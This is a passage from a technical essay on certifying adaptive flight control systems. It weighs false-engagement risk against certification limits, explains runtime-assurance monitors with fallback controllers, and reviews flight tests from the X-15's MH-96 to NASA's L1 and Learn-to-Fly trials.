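Jacklin suggests that leaving activation to the pilot might allow certification at a less demanding level, because the controller would count as a pilot's aid. The example is a Garmin autopilot for Cirrus light aircraft, which has a button that levels the wings. This function can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch, and the FAA certified it as part of the autopilot. It is a useful precedent for pilot activation, but it is not an adaptive controller. The required assurance level still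 depends on what happens if the function fails. A pilot can misjudge an emergency and press the button on a healthy aircraft, and a software fault might engage the controller even if no one presses the button.

### The risk to healthy aircraft

At any moment, nearly all the aircraft carrying the adaptive controller would be healthy. Jacklin warns that a controller able to make rapid changes after damage could also make a healthy aircraft unflyable if its software malfunctions. Certification therefore has to cover the controller engaging by mistake inside the envelope, where it isn't meant to operate.

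An illustrative calculation shows how rare those false engagements would have to be. Every figure in it is an assumption except the 10⁻⁹ limit:

- Damage of a kind that adaptation can help with occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
- Adaptation raises the chance of surviving it from 30 to 70 per cent.
- A false engagement on a healthy aircraft is fatal once in 100 times.

The benefit is 10⁻⁷ × (0.70 − 0.30), or 4 × 10⁻⁸ aircraft saved per hour. If false engagements happen f times per hour, they destroy f/100 aircraft per hour. The benefit therefore exceeds the harm if f is below 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one false engagement in 250,000 hours.

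The certification limit is forty times stricter than the break-even point. A catastrophic failure must happen less than about once in a billion hours, so f/100 must be below 10⁻⁹ and f below 10⁻⁷, or one false engagement in 10 million hours.

The assumed damage rate is almost certainly too high. Boeing gives 78.3 million flight hours for the worldwide fleet of large commercial jets in 2025. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly eight aircraft a year would be severely damaged and, with 30 per cent survival, between five and six would be lost. Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents for the decade from all the causes it counts, or about three a year. Even if all six loss-of-control accidents among them had begun with such damage, the rate would be roughly 10⁻⁸.

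The break-even point falls in step with the damage rate, while the certification limit stays where it is:

| Damage rate per hour | Aircraft saved per hour | Break-even rate of false engagements per hour | Certification limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

At a damage rate of 10⁻⁸, the certification limit is only four times stricter than the break-even point. At 10⁻⁹, a manufacturer could meet the limit with a controller that destroys more aircraft than it saves. The limit equals the break-even point at a damage rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or about one case every five years across the worldwide fleet at 2025 flying hours.

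Pilots would also have to decide how far to trust the system. With a damage rate of 10⁻⁷ and false engagements at the break-even rate, they would see forty false engagements for every real one. With false engagements at the certification limit, the ratio would be one to one, or ten to one if the damage rate were 10⁻⁸.

The manufacturer can also make false engagements less dangerous instead of rarer. If only one false engagement in 10,000 were fatal, the certification limit would allow one false engagement every 100,000 hours. A controller like the one on the SLS might achieve this, because its multiplier tends to return to 1 on a healthy vehicle. But if adaptation is that safe on a healthy aircraft, there is less reason to keep it switched off. The trigger is most useful for a controller that is too risky to run all the time but seldom fatal when it engages by mistake, because neither the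 trigger nor the adaptive law then has to meet the 10⁻⁹ limit alone.

That argument works only if the causes of a false engagement don't also make it more dangerous. A faulty roll-rate sensor could set off the trigger and then feed the adaptive law false data. If engineers had calculated the one-in-100 figure with healthy sensors, it would be far too optimistic for this case. And if that one sensor's failure could bring down the aircraft, the design would break the rule against catastrophic single failures, however rarely the sensor failed.

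### Whether the rule should count lives saved

The 10⁻⁹ limit restricts how often a function may destroy an aircraft, regardless of how many it might save. Suppose a controller engages falsely once in a million hours. On the original assumptions, it destroys 10⁻⁸ aircraft per hour and saves 4 × 10⁻⁸. Over 78.3 million flight hours a year, it would save a net two or three aircraft. The rule would still forbid it, because the harm is ten times the limit.

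This is a serious objection to the rule. Passengers don't know in advance whether they will be on a damaged aircraft or a healthy one with a faulty trigger, so all of them would be safer with the controller. An authority that refuses it also bears some responsibility for the people the controller could have saved.

However, the result depends heavily on the damage rate, the figure the manufacturer knows least about. If the true rate is 10⁻⁸, the same controller saves only 4 × 10⁻⁹ aircraft per hour and still destroys 10⁻⁸, a net loss of about half an aircraft a year. A manufacturer that overestimated the damage rate in good faith could therefore make flying more dangerous, and the authority might need many years of accident data to detect it.

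Counting benefits would also let a manufacturer excuse a careless design by pointing to the accidents it might prevent. The current limit gives engineers a reason to improve the trigger, and a better trigger helps at any damage rate. EASA's draft Issue 3 gives some credit for proven safety benefits, but none where a failure would be most catastrophic. An authority could reasonably go further if it had good data on both the damage rate and the improvement in survival, but the case for an exception currently rests on guesses about both.

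### Alternatives that do not learn

The calculation compares adaptation with doing nothing, which makes adaptation look better than it should. If a non-learning method could raise survival from 30 to 60 per cent, adaptation would add only another 10 percentage points. With damage occurring at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the break-even rate of false engagements would fall from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶.

In one such method, pre-computed reconfiguration, engineers choose a set of likely faults, work out controller gains for each and store them on board. A detector then selects the matching gains in flight. Suppose an aircraft has ten control surfaces, and each can be missing or jammed in one of five positions. That makes 60 single faults and 1,620 combinations of two. If each case needs 1,000 simulations and one computer runs one simulation per second, it can test all the single faults in 17 hours and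 all the pairs in 19 days.

Pre-computed reconfiguration still needs a detector to trigger it, and a wrong diagnosis loads the wrong gains. Its advantage is that engineers have tested every set of gains the detector can select. Jacklin argues that stored gains cannot work well for torn or bent structure because there are too many possible conditions, and suggests learning the right values in flight. But stored gains may not need to match the damage exactly if each set has enough margin to cover similar cases.

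Robust control needs no trigger. Wilkinson and colleagues describe it as designing one fixed controller to tolerate a stated amount of uncertainty. If b is the effectiveness of the ailerons (1 is normal) and k is the gain, so that x′ = bu and u = −kx, the loop can tolerate a delay of 1.57/(bk) seconds. A healthy aircraft (b = 1) with k = 1 can tolerate a delay of 1.57 seconds.

The engineers must set k to 2 from the start to keep the same speed of response after the ailerons lose half their effect. The healthy aircraft then tolerates only 0.79 seconds of delay. Allowing for a three-quarters loss requires a k of 4, which reduces the tolerance to 0.39 seconds. The aircraft therefore has less margin on every flight, for protection it may never need. But the engineers know before approval exactly how much margin is lost, there is no handover, and the controller cannot engage by mistake. No positive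 value of k works if damage reverses the effect of the ailerons, although the adaptive law in the earlier example also fails in that case.

Some damage does not require a special controller design. A bent flap that pushes the aircraft steadily to one side is a constant disturbance, and a PI controller removes the resulting error without learning anything about the aircraft. The case for adaptation is stronger when damage changes the aircraft's response to its controls so much that no single fixed controller setting can cover it.

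Neither stored gains for the control surfaces nor a robust controller would have saved Flight 232, because its control surfaces could not move. A propulsion-only controller could at least have used engine thrust. It turns the pilot's pitch and turn commands into thrust changes, using a fixed law that engineers can test before approval. AIN reports that after the Flight 232 accident at Sioux City, NASA experimented with using engine thrust to control large aircraft. The method needs working engines, preferably on both sides, and it can't make them respond faster or restore the flaps.

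It also has a much simpler trigger, loss of hydraulic power, which shows up directly on the gauges. According to the NTSB, the flight engineer on Flight 232 saw pressure and fluid quantity at zero while the crew were still working through the checklist for shutting down the failed engine. Structural damage is harder to detect because a detector has to infer it from the way the aircraft moves, and turbulence or a bad sensor can cause errors.

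## The case for relying on a certified monitor

A manufacturer can also reverse this arrangement, so that the adaptive controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions and a fixed fallback controller takes over when a runtime monitor finds that the aircraft is approaching a safety limit. Supporters say that only the monitor, the fallback and the switch between controllers then need certifying to the highest level, because these keep the aircraft safe whatever the adaptive controller does. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from Collins Aerospace, claims that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly but the architecture stops this from affecting safety.

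On this view, the controller was never certified, so the question of whether it stays certified after changing itself doesn't arise. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues warn in *ASTM F3269* that people easily mistake runtime assurance for a way of certifying complex flight controllers. Runtime assurance makes the operation safe by bounding a controller that remains uncertified.

### Checking is easier than proving

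Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program that is too complex to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. A small verified program checks that the result is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the result is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, even if someone replaces the fast program every day. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500.

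Flight commands are harder to check, because no quick test can show whether 3 degrees of aileron is the right answer. Sha's monitor instead checks where the command would take the aircraft. If the fallback could still keep the aircraft stable from there, the monitor accepts the command, whether or not it is a good one. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the fallback or the software around it, the fallback runs on time, and it works correctly under every fault the engineers have assumed.

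Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example already in service. Its normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on simpler control laws from the 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the 777 should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope while flying under the normal controller. Both controllers are fixed, so the 777 is a precedent for the architecture but not for putting a learning controller inside it.

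### What the aviation standard requires

The standards body ASTM International first published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for unmanned aircraft, though parts may suit crewed ones. It applies to any function that developers have not assured by accepted methods such as DO-178C, and one of its worked examples is an adaptive controller that uses a neural network.

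The designer surrounds the unassured function with approved components. An input manager checks the sensor data, a monitor watches the aircraft or the function's commands, and a switch passes control to one or more fallbacks. The designer also sets an inner limit, at which the monitor triggers the switch, and an outer limit, beyond which the whole system has failed. The gap between them gives the fallback room to act.

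ASTM then requires the designer to show, before approval, in which flight conditions a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The designer may use the system only in conditions where both are true.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and fallback need the assurance level that the safety assessment requires for the function they protect, up to level A. The fallback may perform worse than the adaptive controller, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. But the fallback has to be safe everywhere the adaptive controller is allowed to operate.

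The manufacturer therefore has to certify a complete conventional controller and then add an adaptive one. Rushby answers the concern that this is more work for little benefit by arguing that the conventional controller can be crude. It has to be safe but doesn't have to perform well, so it could use far fewer gain schedules than usual and cost less to certify, while the adaptive controller provides the performance. Rushby finds the architecture attractive for improving an aircraft's trim and for reducing gain scheduling.

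The other attraction is easier updates. One aim of the 2021 edition is to let manufacturers upgrade the unassured function after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, go further, saying that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. If that is true of a new version loaded in a hangar, it should also be true of one the controller produces in flight.

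An authority still has to accept the argument. ASTM noted in the 2021 edition that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist and one of Nagarajan's co-authors, contributed an example autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a runtime monitor and fallback as its first protection and the pilot as its second. His example is a design sketch and does not constitute FAA approval.

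### Calculating the switching boundary

Suppose the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, must not exceed 15 degrees, and it is rising at 5 degrees per second. The monitor needs 0.2 seconds to detect that the angle has passed its threshold and switch to the fallback controller, and the angle rises by 1 degree in that time. The fallback then reduces the rate steadily to zero over 0.6 seconds. The rate averages 2.5 degrees per second over that period, so the angle rises another 1.5 degrees. The monitor's threshold must therefore be no higher than 12.5 degrees.

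A fixed threshold of 12.5 degrees would suit only that one rate. The fallback in the example slows the rise by about 8.3 degrees per second every second, so at a rate r the angle still to come is

0.2r + r²/(2 × 8.33)

The table gives the latest safe switching angle at several rates. The last column gives the peak if the monitor switches at that angle but damage has halved the fallback's effect, doubling the time needed to stop the rise.

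| Rate of rise (degrees per second) | Latest safe switching angle (degrees) | Peak with a half-effective fallback (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 21.0 |

These figures assume that the adaptive controller holds the rate constant while the monitor reacts, but the case for Simplex can't rely on that assumption. If the controller can speed up the rise as sharply as the fallback can slow it down, the rate reaches 6.7 degrees per second by the time the fallback takes over. The angle then rises by 3.8 degrees in all, so the monitor has to switch at about 11.2 degrees. It needs the extra 1.3 degrees of margin to avoid assuming anything about the adaptive controller's commands beyond the physical limits of the elevator.

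Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are permitted from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in a permitted state because it has not hit anything, but it is not safe because no driver can stop it in time. In the example, an angle of 14 degrees rising at 5 degrees per second is also permitted but not safe. The switching boundary should lie at the edge of the safe states, and engineers have three main ways of finding it.

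A contour of a Lyapunov function for the aircraft under the fallback controller can serve as the boundary. The fallback never lets the function increase, so an aircraft that starts inside the contour stays inside. Such contours usually exclude some safe states. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, with two variables that must each stay between −1 and 1, the contour encloses only about 69 per cent of the permitted states, and the fallback could have recovered from some of the rest.

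Reachability analysis can find a larger region. In *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*, Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues applied it to an automatic landing system, computing the largest set of states that some controller could keep the aircraft inside. But the calculation grows very quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

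The third way is to have the flight computer repeatedly simulate, during flight, what would happen if the fallback took over now. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this on the F-16 fighter. It predicts the path of a fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up, and takes control when that path would only just clear the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

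The uncertified controller in that case was a person, but Auto GCAS is still good evidence for the architecture because nobody had to prove how an unconscious pilot would handle the stick. Its designers also had to keep it from annoying pilots who were flying low on purpose. After a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to, they aimed for recoveries that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

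### Damage and the fallback

If damage doubles the time the fallback needs to stop the rise, a switch at 12.5 degrees lets the angle reach 16.5. The aircraft then exceeds its limit even though the monitor works perfectly, because the boundary was calculated for an intact aeroplane. Damage can also lower the limit itself. If the damaged wing stalls at 12 degrees, the aircraft stalls before the monitor acts.

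Engineers could allow for some damage by switching at 11 degrees, but an intact aircraft would then lose 1.5 degrees of usable angle on every flight. No switching angle helps if the elevator stops working altogether.

A monitor therefore protects best inside the certified envelope, where engineers have shown that the fallback works, but people most want adaptation outside it, where the monitor is weakest. Relying on a monitor thus favors learning inside the envelope, whereas the compromise lets a controller learn only outside it. The benefits of a monitored controller are modest, such as better trim and cheaper gain scheduling, on an aircraft that a fixed controller could already fly.

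The requirements for Auto GCAS reflect the same limit. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system must not start a recovery when the angle of attack is too high, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The designers ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions. They could withdraw the protection in these cases because the pilot normally flies the aircraft.

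A monitor that stays on after an aircraft is damaged may do harm if the controller is adaptive. Suppose the elevator is torn, and the aircraft is flying acceptably because the controller has doubled its gain to compensate. If a gust then carries the aircraft over the boundary, the monitor disconnects the only controller that has learned to fly the damaged aircraft and switches to a fallback designed for an intact elevator.

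Rushby compares the monitor to a guardrail and suggests removing it in such "Hail Mary" situations. But then something has to decide that the aircraft is damaged, which raises the trigger problem again. Rushby doubts that anyone could certify an automatic switchover and expects pilots would never use a manual one. Wilkinson and colleagues add that where direct adaptation leaves no baseline to return to, the case for safety may rest entirely on analysis done before the system enters service.

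### A fallback that adapts

One solution is to design a fallback that can cope with damage. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) proposed a fallback that estimates unexpected forces on the aircraft and cancels them. In one version, it is an L1 adaptive controller. They also added a second monitor. The usual monitor switches to the fallback when the aircraft is about to cross its safety boundary, and the second does so when the estimated forces become larger than they could be on an intact aircraft.

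One simulation of an aircraft's pitching motion introduced a physical failure that roughly tripled the disturbance. In 5,000 runs, the new monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds 99.9 per cent of the time. It missed a disturbance that vibrated 150 times a second, because its filter removed most of the signal, and it could not detect software faults. The boundary monitor handles both cases, but more slowly. When the main controller began to issue random commands, the boundary monitor took 0.31 seconds to switch.

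These results depend on assumptions that exclude much real damage. Wang and colleagues assume that no sensor or actuator fails and that engineers know an upper limit on the size of the disturbance. They also treat the effectiveness of the controls as known and constant, so the proof does not cover an elevator that has lost half its effect. They do not resolve how to move the safety boundary when damage changes the limits.

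The proposal also loses some of the simplicity that made Simplex attractive. Wang and colleagues require engineers to verify the fallback fully, so if the fallback adapts, an authority still has to certify a learning rule.

### Repeated switching

A monitor that returns control to the adaptive controller too readily can cause an oscillation. In the example, suppose the fallback lowers the nose at up to 5 degrees per second and the monitor returns control as soon as the angle falls to 12.5 degrees. If the adaptive controller immediately pulls up again, with the same limits on how fast it can move the nose, the angle swings between 11 and 15 degrees every 2.8 seconds. The aircraft never exceeds its limit, but the ride would be very uncomfortable.

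Engineers usually deal with this by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the adaptive controller than for switching to the fallback. The monitor might wait until the angle has stayed below 10 degrees for some time, or keep the fallback in control until a person resets the system. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. But after a false alarm, the aircraft loses the benefit of adaptation for as long as the fallback stays in control.

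Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that replaces the switch with a filter. The filter lets safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command, so the transition is smooth and the chatter disappears. The filter needs more computation than the switch, and engineers have to verify a program that solves an optimisation problem many times a second.

### Slow drift

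An adaptive controller can deteriorate for hours without crossing any boundary. When its parameters drift under a steady disturbance, the tracking error can keep shrinking while the loop becomes less tolerant of delay, so a monitor that watches only the aircraft's motion does not detect the problem. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly point out that parameter estimates can reduce robustness even when they stay within their permitted range.

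Supporters can reply that the fallback does not inherit the drifted parameters. When the adaptive controller becomes unstable, the monitor switches to a controller that still has the margins it had when it was approved. This reply is sound if the boundary already allows for the worst command the learner can give, as the 11.2-degree threshold does. Drift then degrades performance and causes unwanted switching, but does not cause the loss of the aircraft.

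Drift in the aircraft's own condition is more dangerous. The force on the elevator grows with the square of airspeed, so an adaptive controller that lets the speed fall by 29 per cent halves the fallback's effect. On an intact aircraft, a switch at 12.5 degrees would then let the angle reach 16.5 degrees, as in the case of damage. The boundary therefore has to depend on the angle, its rate of change, the speed and anything else that affects how well the fallback works. A monitor also protects only against dangers for which someone has set a limit. An adaptive controller that shook the tail at its natural frequency could weaken the structure without exceeding 15 degrees.

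### Faults that defeat both

The monitor and the learner may rely on the same sensor. If the angle-of-attack sensor sticks at 5 degrees, an adaptive controller may keep raising the nose to reach a higher target angle, and the monitor won't stop it because it receives the same reading.

Suppose the adaptive controller drives the aircraft towards its limit once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such event in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft exceeds its limit once in a billion hours, which is about what the rules allow for a catastrophic failure. But if 1 per cent of those events come from a sensor fault that also stops the monitor from detecting them, the rate is at least one in 10 million hours, a hundred times too high. The design would also break the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

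ASTM's input manager is meant to catch such faults. A constant reading of 5 degrees would pass a range check, so ASTM also requires the designer to test whether independent measurements agree. If the aircraft is pitching up and slowing down while the sensor reads exactly 5 degrees, the input manager can mark the reading as invalid. ASTM also allows several monitors that use different methods and inputs.

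Running the monitor and the adaptive program on the same computer creates a similar weakness, since the program might overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processing time. Sha suggests putting the fallback on a separate programmable chip, where faults in the main computer's operating system cannot affect it.

The monitor and the learner can also be designed from the same mistaken model of the aircraft. If the designers' equations overstate the power of the elevator, the learner's reference model may call for responses the aircraft can't produce, and the monitor may switch to the fallback too late, even with perfect sensors. Engineers can guard against this better than against most errors in an adaptive system because the fallback is fixed. They can measure in flight tests whether it takes 0.6 seconds to stop the rise, and correct the switching boundary before approval.

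## What flight tests and accidents show

Adaptive controllers are hard to get approved, and manufacturers have little reason to try unless adapting in flight makes aircraft safer than a good fixed controller does. Engineers have been flight-testing this since the 1960s, on vehicles ranging from a hypersonic rocket plane to a radio-controlled racer.

The fairest test would be to fly the same aircraft with the same fault twice, once with an adaptive controller and once with a fixed one. Few trials have come close. Several did not include a fixed controller for comparison, and most used faults that engineers could switch off.

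### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a piloted rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. The X-15s made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, with a top speed of Mach 6.7 and a top altitude of 354,200 feet (Barshi, Statler and Orr, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*). On the first two aircraft, pilots selected the gains of the stability system by hand. The third, the X-15-3, flew 65 times with an adaptive controller called the MH-96, starting in December 1961.

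During a single X-15 flight, dynamic pressure, which determines how much force a deflected surface produces, ranged from almost nothing at the top of the climb to as much as 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain schedule would have needed good measurements of the air to handle that range. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked without them.

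The controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with that of a simple model, which completed about 63 per cent of a commanded change in half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It multiplied the difference by a gain, and raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The gain needed to start the oscillation was larger in thin air than in thick air, so the controller could find a suitable gain without measurements of speed or altitude. But this left almost no stability margin, because the controller kept the gain close to the level at which the system became unstable.

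NASA found that with this method, the aircraft responded in nearly the same way in essentially all conditions where its control surfaces were effective. The greatest improvement came during re-entry, when conditions changed most. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and the controller still worked when engineers changed the aircraft's configuration. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic parts failed in flight, because duplicate channels, monitors and the adaptive gain compensated.

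NASA also found two weaknesses. The pilot's commands and other stray signals could make the controller reduce its gain at the wrong time. The gain sometimes rose past the critical value. Mechanical imperfections and saturated electronics then turned a small oscillation into a growing one.

Any advantage or fault of the X-15-3 compared with the other two X-15s could have come from something other than its adaptive gain, because its MH-96 controller also had features that a fixed controller could have had. It made the pilot's stick command a rate of rotation, and it automatically blended the small rocket thrusters with the control surfaces. NASA attributed most of the pilots' remarks about unusual handling to the rate command, not to adaptation.

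### The fatal flight of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up, killing its pilot, US Air Force Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The trouble began outside the adaptive controller, in an experiment carried in the right wingtip pod. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the experiment's motor began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Adams reported malfunction lights for the computer and the instruments, and a little later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The flight controller on the ground acknowledged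 the reports but kept telling him he looked good.

Meanwhile the nose was drifting slowly to the right. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and the evidence suggests that Adams responded to one as if it were the other when he took direct control of the thrusters. He did not correct the drift. At 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5.

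The MH-96 did its worst damage after the spin. Barshi and colleagues give this sequence:

- 10:34:30: after three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive at 45 degrees.
- 10:34:37: the MH-96 began a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second.
- 10:34:54: the aircraft began to break up.

Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate like this at or near its maximum gain. At high altitude the controller raised its gain to that maximum because the control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air. The same gain would be far too high in thicker air. A surface moving at its maximum speed also lags behind its commands, which makes an oscillation harder to stop.

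Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual thruster control, as he was supposed to. He appears to have forgotten under an extremely high workload. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing experiment, and believe the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

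Control theorists have focused more on the adaptive law itself. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances of the accident with a full simulation of the aircraft and a detailed model of the MH-96. They then used later stability theory to design a replacement they call provably correct. The strongest version of this argument is that a modern adaptive law would have flown every X-15 flight safely.

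A control law with a known stability margin might well have avoided the limit cycle, since the MH-96 was designed to operate at the edge of instability. But the claim about every flight is too strong, because a better adaptive law would not have stopped the arcing, made the attitude display clearer or led ground control to abort. A stability proof also normally assumes that the sensors and the computer have clean electrical power, and on this flight they did not.

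The accident record alone is weak evidence against adaptation. Even if the MH-96 had made no difference to safety, there would have been a 65 in 199 chance, or about one in three, that the programme's one fatal flight would be in the X-15-3. The strong evidence against the controller comes from the reconstruction of the last 17 seconds before the break-up.

According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the SLS controller borrows concepts from the X-15. Like the X-15's MH-96 controller, it monitors for oscillation, but it does not deliberately induce it as the MH-96 did.

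### Failures that engineers can switch on

Later test teams mostly simulated failures in software, so that a pilot could cancel them. Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, in *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, mention a modified F-16 with a "self-designing" controller, which estimated the aircraft's response in flight and recalculated its commands accordingly. They also describe a design for a tailless fighter in which a fixed controller cancels the aerodynamics it models and a neural network learns to correct the remaining error, for example after a failure.

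In December 1998, Boeing and the US Air Force made two flights with an adaptive controller on the X-36, a remotely piloted scale model of a tailless fighter, under a programme called RESTORE. Both flights included simulated failures of the aircraft's control surfaces. Two flights can show that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

NASA's NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter, is a better comparison because pilots flew it with the adaptation both on and off. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe how the F-15 design uses a neural network to add corrections that help the pilot after damage or control surface failure. In one set of flights, the computer held one stabilator (half of the movable horizontal tail) still while the pilot flew in formation. In another, it used the canards,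 the small surfaces ahead of the wing, to make the aircraft less stable in pitch.

In the stabilator tests, adaptation generally improved the response in pitch but made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's late corrections add to the motion. An aircraft can therefore follow its reference model more closely in one axis while becoming harder to fly in another.

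NASA later tested much simpler adaptive laws on an F/A-18. Two pilots flew a fixed controller and three adaptive versions of it, the simplest of which adapted one parameter in pitch and one in roll. The simulated failures ranged from reduced damping to strong coupling between the two axes. The engineers included precise tasks because a pilot who flies gently may never come into conflict with the controller. On both the NF-15B and the F/A-18, the pilot could switch from the research controller back to conventional flight controls.

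Adaptive control has a longer service record on guided bombs, but those flights are weak evidence about airliners, because a bomb carries nobody, flies once and never has to keep what it has learned through years of service. Xargay and colleagues also criticise the adaptive controllers that the Air Force and Boeing flew in the late 1990s. They write that the engineers seemed to defeat the purpose of adapting when they scheduled the adaptive settings by flight condition and relied heavily on large numbers of random simulations.

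### L1 control on a small drone

One of the clearest flight results in favour of adaptation comes from L1 control. Xargay and colleagues report on a small unmanned aircraft that flew with a commercial autopilot, both alone and with an L1 controller added. When one aileron or the rudder suddenly locked in place, the aircraft recovered quickly with the L1 controller but became unstable with the autopilot alone.

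The comparison uses the same aircraft and the same faults, which most trials do not. But the account contains no evidence that the autopilot's makers had designed it for a locked control surface. A fixed controller with more margin, or with stored gains for a jammed aileron, might also have recovered.

The team also tested the Rohrs counterexample in flight. They added artificial dynamics to the drone's measured response, with a lightly damped oscillation at about the fastest rate the aircraft and autopilot could follow. The drone remained stable throughout. It followed slow commands well and faster ones progressively worse, as the theory predicts when commands change faster than the L1 filter allows.

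In a ground test with the real autopilot hardware, engineers simulated a bending vibration and then a sudden disturbance, and the output oscillated for about five seconds. The adaptive estimate had reached the edge of its parameter range, which was too narrow for the disturbance. Xargay and colleagues say that a wider range would easily have avoided the problem. But an authority would have to approve the wider range, and the worst time for the estimate to reach its limit is just after a fault.

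The best-known L1 results for AirSTAR, NASA's subscale airliner project, come from a simulator. Only the handling tests with reduced stability, described earlier, included the fixed controller. In another run, the left engine went from full thrust to none in less than half a second during a steep climb. The pilot flew this run once with each system, without rehearsal, and lost control when the stick moved the surfaces directly. With L1 control, the failure was a "nonevent". The result shows the value of some automatic stabilisation, which a fixed controller can also provide.

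Xargay and colleagues also had to compare L1 control with direct control at high angles of attack, because the fixed controller was designed only for angles up to 10 degrees. L1 control held the aircraft at 14, 20 and 26 degrees, where direct control let it roll and swing sideways.

NASA later flew L1 control on the AirSTAR aircraft itself, and pilots at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew it on a Learjet belonging to Calspan, a flight-research company. Calspan's computers can make the Learjet handle like a different or less stable aircraft. A safety pilot can take over at any time, and the system disconnects automatically if the aircraft exceeds set limits.

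### Learning to fly from a poor first guess

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project relied more on adaptation than most trials. Each aircraft had to estimate its own aerodynamics in flight and adjust its controller to match, starting with very little information. Snyder and colleagues report 13 flights over about two and a half weeks at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia, using two kinds of small aircraft. The E1 was a propeller-driven racer built from a radio-control kit, and the Woodstock was a glider with an unusual joined wing. The initial estimate of the E1's aerodynamics came from a completely different aircraft of similar size.

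Learning and control work against each other because the aircraft learns by making small test movements and measuring its response, while a good controller suppresses small movements. In early simulations, each worked well alone, but the Woodstock's control surfaces intermittently buzzed when the two ran together. Some estimates of control power were wrong by 30 to 50 per cent. The engineers eventually fixed the problem by changing which mathematical terms the learning program could use.

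The most impressive flights were on an E1 that software had made unstable in pitch. In the hardest case, the remote pilot could barely control it, even with the stick at or near its limits. Under the adaptive controller, the aircraft went through a couple of large pitch oscillations as the controller adapted to the instability, then flew smoothly to a waypoint. A second attempt also succeeded.

For the first few seconds, however, the controller was still using an initial guess that the aircraft was stable, and Snyder and colleagues point out that robustness is critical then. Adaptation was also compared with a person who had no stabilising computer. Some fighters are unstable by design and fly with fixed controllers, so instability alone does not require learning if engineers know about it beforehand.

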